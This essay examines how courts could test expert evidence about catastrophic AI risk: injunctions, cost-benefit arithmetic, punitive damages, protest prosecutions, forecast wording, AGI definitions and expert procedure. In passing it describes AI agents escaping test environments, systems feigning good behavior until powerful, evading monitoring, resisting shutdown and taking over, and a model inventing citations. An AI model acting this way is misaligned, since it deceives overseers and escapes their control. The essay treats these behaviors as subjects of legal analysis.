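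In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a hazardous-waste landfill in the village of Wilsonville and dig up the waste, after experts had predicted leaks and a possible chemical explosion. The court considered substantial injury highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the test too rigid, and wrote that a judge should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. Under Ryan's approach, a well-supported forecast of a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe might justify an injunction against an AI company. The principle is sensible, since people take precautions against unlikely disasters all the time. But it gives plaintiffs a reason to describe the worst outcome they can imagine, so it would work only if judges still insisted on reliable evidence of the probability.

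Experts would also have to address the public interest. Developers would call witnesses to describe the medical research and economic growth that a halt would delay. Uthmeier responds that OpenAI's leaders have themselves endorsed restraint. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," his office wrote in the motion that Stan described. OpenAI said it wants rules for the whole industry and not just for one company, which differs from Florida's request.

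### When is a precaution worth its cost?

A plaintiff who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused an injury. The harm must have been foreseeable, though usually only its general type. Foreseeability is already in dispute in a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where OpenAI argues that it could not have known what a ChatGPT user was planning (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A developer would find it harder to make that argument about the next break-in by an AI agent. Developers would also struggle to call a larger disaster unforeseeable, because several of their chief executives have publicly warned of one.

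Care is reasonable if it is in proportion to the danger. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that sank after breaking loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. A careful person takes a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. When a precaution would remove only part of the risk, P should be the part it removes.

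US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, L for the extinction of eight billion people is $80 quadrillion, not counting future generations. Suppose a company could remove a tenth of the risk from its AI by spending $5 billion a year on safety.

| Annual risk of extinction | Expected loss per year | Value of removing a tenth of the risk | Worth $5 billion? |
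|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | $80 million | No |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $8 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $800 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $800 trillion | $80 trillion | Yes |

If the risk is 1 in 100 million, the level Russell thought people would accept, the company would be wasting its money. If it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is several times what the whole world produces in a year. The experts could argue about the value of a life, but doubling it would only double the expected loss, whereas the probabilities in the table differ by a factor of a million. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the probability, which is the hardest number to prove.

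The expert doesn't have to prove an exact number, though, only that the annual risk is above about 1 in 1.6 million, the level above which the $5 billion is worth spending. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, or about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is nearly 80 times that threshold. The AI specialists' estimate was higher still. Since both estimates are above the threshold, the disagreement between the two groups makes no difference here, and the dispute would be about whether any such estimate has a sound basis.

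The expert would also have to show that the precaution removed a tenth of the risk, but nobody has measured the effect of any safeguard on the chance of extinction. The calculation assumes that all the risk comes from one company. If the defendant accounts for a fifth of the worldwide risk, the threshold is five times as high.

Halting development is a much more expensive precaution, because B includes everything people would lose by waiting. About 60 million people die every year. If AGI would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 600,000 deaths, a loss of $6 trillion at the same value per life. To be worthwhile, a pause would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 13,000, about 1,200 times the reduction needed to justify the $5 billion. Some experts' estimates are easily high enough, but the defense would have its own expert on the lives that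 AI might save, and that forecast would need a reliable method too.

Many lawyers would distrust this calculation. When L is $80 quadrillion, almost any imaginable danger can justify almost any expense, including the dangers that critics saw in the Large Hadron Collider. Judges also rarely give jurors Hand's formula, and usually tell them to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. The arithmetic still shows which facts matter and how precisely an expert needs to know them.

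A statute can make the calculation unnecessary. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The legislature defined catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. If the attorney general sued a company for ignoring its own plan, an expert would only have to compare the plan with what the company did.

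### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Negligence law compensates people for injuries that have already happened, so it would not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a claim. Even a disaster that killed a few million people would bankrupt any AI company long before it had paid for the harm. Developers therefore have too little financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

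In 2024, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way to close this gap. If an AI system causes a smaller injury and the developer's conduct also risked an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. The company would then pay for the possible catastrophe in advance, through cases that can reach a court. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, but Weil would allow them without either.

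The idea extends an older economic argument. A polluter that is caught only one time in four should pay four times the damage when caught, or polluting will be profitable. Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and leads on average to 100 successful lawsuits over smaller injuries. The expected loss from extinction is $80 billion, so each lawsuit should add $800 million to the damages. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 100 million, each should add only $8 million.

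Weil would also vary the award according to how closely the smaller injury is related to the larger danger. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the precautions that would have prevented it would probably do little to prevent a loss of control of AGI. An agent that breaks out of a test environment is much more relevant, since better containment would reduce both risks.

An expert in such a case would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was when the company acted, how many smaller injuries to expect, and how far the same precautions would have prevented both. Gonzalez Rogers kept probabilities of catastrophe out of Musk's trial, but a court applying Weil's rule would need one to calculate the award. If that probability were wrong by a factor of ten, the award would be wrong by the same factor.

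The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a $145 million punitive award to a couple who had received $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above nine times the compensation would be valid. An award of $800 million on top of $1 million would be far above that ratio. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not in the case. Under Weil's proposal, those people would be nearly all of humanity. A supporter could cite a 1993 decision in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage than it did, though that scheme mostly threatened the company that sued.

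Some critics doubt that liability is the right tool. In 2025, Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, proposed that private bodies supervised by the government certify developers that volunteer for inspection. Certification would protect these developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Inspectors would then set standards in advance, leaving juries less power to set them afterwards. Weil prefers liability because it leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who know most about their own systems.

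Weil's proposal also works only if smaller accidents come before a catastrophe. A system that feigned good behavior until it was powerful enough to stop would produce no earlier lawsuits in which a court could penalize the developer. And a company facing an $800 million penalty for a minor incident would have a strong reason to hide it or settle quietly, leaving experts without the incident records they need.

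### The Stop AI prosecutions

Criminal defendants can also raise extinction risk as a defense. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* describes Stop AI as a loosely organized group that wants a permanent international ban on AI development. The group's members have repeatedly blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Before a planned trial of two of them, Stop AI announced that it would argue necessity, because "OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone".

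Necessity excuses a crime that a person commits to prevent something worse. In California the defendant has to prove that all of the following are more likely than not true:

- the defendant acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil;
- there was no adequate legal alternative;
- the act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided;
- the defendant actually believed that the act was necessary;
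- a reasonable person would have believed so too;
- the defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

If the defense has no evidence for one of these, the judge can keep the whole argument from the jury.

An AI expert could help to show that the danger was serious and that a reasonable person might fear it. But even a perfectly reliable forecast of a 1 percent annual risk would not establish an emergency on the day of a protest. An AI researcher also could not say much about whether the protesters had legal alternatives, such as lobbying, lawsuits and lawful demonstrations. In 2021 the Washington Supreme Court refused to let a climate protester who had blocked a railway use the necessity defense, because he had reasonable legal alternatives, however serious climate change might be.

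Wynd Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. According to the San Francisco District Attorney, she and other protesters sat in front of OpenAI's offices on February 22, 2025, after the group had chained and padlocked the front door. The protest was on a Saturday, which makes it even harder to argue that it delayed AGI. In June 2026 a jury found her guilty of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse (Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026)). She began a 14-day jail sentence in August, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026).

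It is unclear whether the trial judge let an expert testify about extinction, or told the jurors that they could consider necessity. Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco* reported that the defense had tried to make Altman testify, and that an earlier judge left that decision to the trial judge. Ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported that the jurors were not persuaded that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law, so they probably heard at least some of the argument. A juror could have agreed with her about the danger and still convicted her on the grounds that chaining a door would not reduce it, so the verdict doesn't show that the jurors thought AI was safe.

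Protesters may have a narrower defense if they honestly believed that necessity made their conduct legal. A California appeals court rejected the necessity defense in an animal-rights trespass case, but held that the defendant should have been allowed to argue that he held this mistaken belief (Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*). He had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that his plan was lawful. This defense can apply to crimes that require a specific intent, including trespass with intent to interfere with a business, one of Kaufmyn's four convictions. A lawyer's advice before the protest would help a Stop AI member make this defense more than an AI researcher's forecast at trial.

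## How can a witness put a forecast so that a court can test it?

Elon Musk told the jurors in Oakland that he expected AI to be "smarter than any human" as soon as the following year. He was a fact witness, so nobody required him to say at what, or how anyone would find out. An expert in one of the new lawsuits about AI risk would do well to answer those questions in the written report. An opponent can examine a forecast properly if it includes:

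- an event, defined by a test that someone other than the witness can apply;
- a date;
- a probability or a range of outcomes;
- the data and method, in enough detail for another expert to repeat the work;
- the assumptions, including what companies and governments will do in the meantime;
- a result that would show the forecast was wrong, or at least make the witness change it.

### Three predictions reworked

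A witness who wanted to defend something like Musk's prediction could base it on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model completes half the time:

> There is about a two-in-three chance that, by the end of November 2027, the best public model will have a time horizon of 90 to 270 hours on the tasks METR used in November 2026. The range comes from extending METR's trend at several doubling times and assumes developers keep increasing their computing power at the recent rate. A figure below 60 hours would mean the trend has broken.

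The one-in-three chance is a judgment, and the rest of the forecast comes from measurement and arithmetic. The witness can defend that chance by pointing to how far METR's original trend missed, but the opponent can ask why it isn't one in two. The witness also has to name the set of tasks, because METR's estimates have shifted when it changed the tasks, and state what happens to the forecast if METR stops using that set.

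The testable forecast leaves out most of what Musk meant. A model that can do 270 hours of programming isn't necessarily smarter than any human, and jurors may wonder what programming has to do with the case. The witness would have to explain the connection, which Musk's wording let him avoid.

Stuart Russell's prediction about competition is harder to rework. He testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and that its lead would keep growing. Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that he described this "winner-take-all" struggle as itself a threat to humanity. A testable version might be:

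> Two years after a company first has a model that can do the work of its research staff, its lead over its closest competitor, measured in months on the same tests, will be longer than it was at the start. This assumes that the company keeps its methods secret and no government intervenes. If the lead has shrunk, the prediction was wrong.

An opponent could now look at what happened to earlier leads. OpenAI was clearly ahead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and competitors had comparable models about a year later. Russell could answer that a system able to do AI research would speed up its owner's progress in a way that GPT-4 did not. That would be a reasonable reply, and it would give the two sides something specific to argue about. But the new version leaves out the prospect of one company controlling most of the world's economic activity, which was the part most likely to alarm jurors.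 A technical lead doesn't automatically bring economic control, and Musk's lawyers would probably have needed an economist to connect the two.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. On November 9, 2026, he began a public lecture in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He was not testifying in court, but he did better than most because he defined his terms. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He found it hard to say what "high" meant, but said the risk was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

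A week later Christiano said that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10 percent if developers raced ahead without precautions (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). This is compatible with his earlier estimate of 50 percent over three years, which works out to about 21 percent a year if the risk is the same every year. If the first year's risk were only 10 percent, the risk in each of the next two would have to be about 25 percent, and he did say that much of the danger lay further out.

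A witness with similar views could put the forecast like this. The shutdown test and the conditions for changing the estimate are additions, not Christiano's own:

> If no law or agreement slows the leading developers, the chance of an AI takeover by November 9, 2029 is about 50 percent. "Takeover" means that AI systems are pursuing goals their developers did not choose and the US government has tried and failed to shut them down. The figure rests on judgment rather than calculation. It would fall by at least half if, at the end of 2027, AI still could not do most of an AI company's research, or if outside testers had repeatedly given the best models a chance to evade monitoring and none had tried.

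Jurors would no longer have to guess whether "high" means 10 percent or 50. They would also know that the forecast assumes nobody slows development, so a developer that has paused training could argue that the forecast doesn't apply. But the shutdown test, unlike Christiano's wording, excludes a takeover that nobody resists, perhaps because the systems have persuaded everyone that things are going well.

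The bigger problem is that a court still can't test the forecast of an AI takeover itself. If AI systems did take over, no court would be able to confirm the forecast, and if they didn't, that would not prove a 50 percent forecast wrong. The two conditions for changing the estimate are the useful parts, because people can check them in 2027.

Dividing the forecast into steps would also help. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. If only a superintelligent system could take over, a takeover risk above 10 percent in the same circumstances implies that such a system would do so at least three times in ten. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A lawyer could question him separately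 about how soon developers will build it and how likely they are to lose control of it. A witness might do best to testify about these steps and leave out the 50 percent figure, since nobody has shown a reliable method for producing it and including it could get the whole opinion excluded.

All of these dates may fall after the trial. An expert who submits a report nine months beforehand could add a few forecasts that come due before the jury sits, such as METR's figure on the first day of trial. Suppose that a skilled forecaster would be right nine times in ten and a careless one half the time. One correct forecast multiplies the odds that the witness is skilled by only 1.8, but five in a row multiply them by about 19 (1.8^5), if the forecasts are independent. Forecasts about the same technology usually aren't, so the real figure would be lower. Accuracy on short-term questions has not so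 far shown whose estimates of catastrophe to trust, but it would still be better evidence than an expert's confidence.

### Who decides what counts as AGI?

None of the reworked predictions uses the term AGI. Lawyers have twice tried to make large sums of money depend on what AGI means, and neither attempt settled the question.

OpenAI had licensed some of its technology to Microsoft, but the license covered only "pre-AGI" systems. In the *Complaint* he filed in a San Francisco court in 2024, Musk asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI, which would have put it outside the license. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, a model he said OpenAI was still developing. He described AGI as a machine "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". His evidence included GPT-4's scores on the bar exam (90th percentile), a test of verbal reasoning (99th percentile) and an exam for wine waiters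 (77 percent).

The definition leaves unclear how many tasks make a "wide variety" and whether the human is an average person or an expert. Exam results can't settle this, because a system might pass the bar exam and still be unable to run a lawsuit. Musk also quoted Microsoft researchers who thought GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI, but OpenAI's lawyers could equally have cited the word "incomplete" to argue that it wasn't AGI.

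OpenAI's lawyers denied in *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024) that the technology was AGI and told the court to expect disputes between experts. Musk dropped the case on June 11, 2024, before any such dispute took place, but kept the right to sue again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024). He repeated the request in the federal *Complaint* he filed that August and added two newer versions of GPT-4. The issue did not reach the jury either, because only the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims went to trial. No judge has decided whether any system is AGI.

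Microsoft and OpenAI had more freedom than a court because they could write their own test for AGI, and Willison (2026) traces the several they tried in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter and the 2019 contract that became a trial exhibit both define AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would reportedly achieve AGI only once it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

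On April 27, 2026, the day before Musk took the stand, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms. Microsoft would keep a license until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer had any effect. OpenAI had apparently never declared AGI, so the panel had nothing to verify.

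An accountant could apply the $100 billion test, but a company might make that much from a very popular chatbot that fell well short of AGI. The charter's definition is closer to what people mean by AGI, but someone would have to list all economically valuable work and decide how much of it counts as "most". A panel can use its judgment, so neither company could have known in advance how it would vote. The two companies, which had the most at stake, ended up preferring calendar dates.

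An expert should therefore avoid the term "AGI" where possible and name the ability that matters to the case, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself to another company's servers. But the nonprofits that sued five AI developers in San Francisco in November claim that developing AGI is itself unlawful, so their experts will have to define it.

### Court-appointed experts

Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint an expert, either from names the parties suggest or independently. The expert must report any findings to both sides, and either side may then depose the expert, call the expert at trial and cross-examine. In a civil case like Musk's, the parties pay the expert. The parties may still call their own experts, and the judge decides whether to tell the jury that the court appointed this one.

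Justice Breyer encouraged judges in *Joiner* to use their power to appoint experts, but they rarely do. In a survey published in 1993 by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, about four-fifths of the judges who replied had never appointed an expert. Those who had were mostly satisfied, and they reported that the outcome almost always agreed with the expert's advice. This could mean that the experts were right or that nobody was willing to disagree with them.

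The best-known example comes from the lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing thousands of these cases, appointed a panel of four scientists from different fields. About two years later they reported that the existing research did not show that implants caused diseases of the immune system or connective tissue. Many courts relied on the report. When the plaintiffs' lawyers discovered that one panelist had received money from an implant manufacturer during the work, they tried to have the panel's findings thrown out, but Pointer refused.

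Finding neutral experts on AGI would be harder. Many of the leading researchers work for AI companies or own shares in them, and many others have publicly called for restrictions. Researchers also disagree widely about the risk. Among the AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the most worried quarter put the risk of extinction at least 48 times as high as the least worried quarter did. A judge who picked one of these specialists at random would have had an even chance of getting someone from one of those two quarters. If juries followed the court's expert as reliably as the 1993 survey suggests, the choice of expert would nearly decide the case.

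Each side could instead nominate one expert and let those two choose a third, as parties to an arbitration often do. Asking the panel a narrower question would probably help more. Pointer's scientists assessed what existing studies showed and did not have to predict anything. A panel on AI could similarly say whether an experiment supports the conclusion a party's expert draws from it. Researchers could often agree on that even if they disagree about the risk of extinction.

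### Questioning rival experts together

Australian courts and tribunals developed a different method, called concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". Each side's experts write reports as usual, then meet without the lawyers and prepare a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about, and why. At the hearing they take the oath together and sit side by side. The judge works through the disagreements, asks each expert to respond and lets them question one another. The lawyers also question them.

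In a case about AGI, the experts' joint statement might help the court more than the hearing. Two experts could agree that METR measured a 27-hour time horizon, mostly on programming tasks, and disagree only about whether the trend will continue outside software. Cross-examination might make them seem to disagree about everything.

Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal evaluated the procedure in 2005 and found that its members generally liked it and found the evidence easier to compare. English judges and experts were also mostly positive after a pilot in Manchester, although it covered few cases. England added the procedure to its court rules in 2013. These reports of satisfaction don't show that judges reached more accurate decisions, which would be very hard to measure.

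The main objection is that a confident speaker can dominate a quieter expert who is right. The judge also has to understand the subject well enough to lead the discussion, and a jury might take the judge's questions as hints. American judges who have tried the method have mostly used it without a jury. A hearing on whether to admit an AGI forecast would be a good place for it. It might also suit a jury trial, though someone would need to test that with mock juries first, since calling a rival expert in the usual way seems to make jurors distrust both experts without helping them find the flaws.

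### The English expert's duty to the court

In England, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the paying client. The expert's report must say so and set out the facts and assumptions behind the opinion. Where experts disagree, it must also summarize the range of opinion and explain the witness's own position. An English expert who put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent would have to tell the judge that many researchers put it far lower, while an American expert could usually leave the other side to point that out.

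The UK Supreme Court reinforced the duty in *Jones v. Kaney* (2011). A psychologist had supported an injured man's claim that he had post-traumatic stress. She then signed a joint statement, drafted by the other side's expert, saying that he did not have it and had been deceitful. She later said that the statement did not reflect her views and that she had felt pressured to sign it. Her client had to settle for much less, and the court allowed him to sue her. Experts therefore have to be careful with joint statements. The case also shows that one expert can give way to another when they confer without lawyers.

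The duty doesn't remove all bias. In surveys by Bond Solon, a company that trains expert witnesses, around a quarter of the experts have said that lawyers pressed them to change a report in a way that damaged their impartiality. The duty also doesn't stop lawyers from choosing experts for their views. A plaintiff's lawyer could consult ten AI researchers and call the most worried of them, who would testify honestly. English courts can require both sides to choose a joint expert, which avoids this problem but brings back the difficulty of finding someone neutral.

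### A reference book for judges

Judges can also educate themselves with the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a non-binding guide from the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies. Judges have cited earlier editions in hundreds of opinions. The fourth edition, released at the end of 2025, has a new chapter on AI that explains how developers build machine-learning systems and how errors and bias get into them, and suggests questions for judges to ask. The chapter should help a judge follow an AI expert's testimony and notice a missing step in the expert's reasoning, but it mainly covers systems that people already use.

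Some lawyers object that a judge who relies on a book is using an expert nobody can cross-examine. Politics can also affect the book's contents. In February 2026, the Center removed the new edition's chapter on climate science after Republican state attorneys general complained that it was biased. Experts agree far more on climate science than on any forecast about AGI, so a chapter that took a position on extinction would probably fare worse.

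### Funding and public advocacy

Judges will rarely exclude an expert for bias, but jurors may consider bias when deciding how much to believe. Opposing lawyers will look for money first. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about the dangers of AI, gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to start Russell's research center at Berkeley. A lawyer could suggest that the center would lose support if Russell decided AI was safe. A plaintiff's lawyer could make a similar argument about a defense expert who owns shares in an AI company. The shares are probably the stronger incentive, because their value could depend directly on the verdict.

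Advocacy is harder to judge. A scientist who becomes convinced of a danger will naturally warn people about it, so a record of warnings doesn't show that the opinion was based on something other than the evidence. But a public campaigner has more to lose by admitting a mistake. It helps if the witness has published results that contradict their own position, or made dated forecasts before anyone sued.

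Christiano would be an awkward witness for either side in a case against OpenAI. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, yet he thinks AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. He stressed in November that he was speaking as a private citizen, so OpenAI would resist attempts to use his estimates as its own statements. Jurors might find him more believable because he was criticizing an organization he helps to oversee.

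### Experts who use AI

An expert can also lose credibility by letting an AI write the report. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to a Minnesota law against using deepfakes to influence elections, the state's attorney general submitted a sworn statement about the dangers of deepfakes from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The statement cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

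Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting. He had apparently left himself notes to add citations, and the model had made some up in response. He stood by his opinions and offered a corrected version. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the statement and refused to accept the correction. She said that an expert on the dangers of AI had fallen for "the siren call of relying too heavily on AI". She did not doubt his qualifications or think he had meant to deceive her, but false citations in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury had destroyed his credibility with the court.

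This was harsh, because real articles might have supported the same points. But a judge who can't check the science has to rely on the expert's care, and Hancock had not checked his own sources. Ellison still won at that stage because Provinzino had other reasons for refusing to block the law. A side that called an AGI expert might lose over a similar mistake if its whole case depended on the forecast.

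Using AI to argue for a conclusion chosen in advance is a more serious problem than invented citations, which are easy to find. In a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion, the victims' lawyers said that an expert for the manufacturer 3M had used ChatGPT to produce more than 80 percent of his report. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* quotes one of his prompts, "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding." The prompt suggests that the expert had chosen his conclusion before he looked at the evidence, and an opposing lawyer could use it against him on cross-examination.

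*UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that Justice Joanna Smith advised expert witnesses at a conference in November 2026 to disclose their use of AI without being asked. She had helped to lead a Civil Justice Council group that recommended a formal rule requiring experts to declare when AI had produced or informed a significant part of a report, describe the method and confirm that using AI was appropriate. Smith thought the main danger was that experts would let AI replace their own judgment. In a recent family case, *Cornwall Council v. M*, a social worker had used Microsoft's Copilot to help write assessments of a child's parents and relatives, and the judge felt unable to give the assessments much weight.

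A disclosure rule would affect AI researchers more than most experts, because they use AI systems constantly. A researcher may run thousands of trials on a model, have an AI agent write the code and use another model to grade the answers. This is proper, and a court could not learn much about AI from someone who refused to use it. The researcher should keep the prompts, code and results so that the other side can repeat the experiment, and should check by hand a sample of anything an AI has graded. The researcher has to form their own opinion about what the results mean for a future system, because the AI can't defend that opinion in court.
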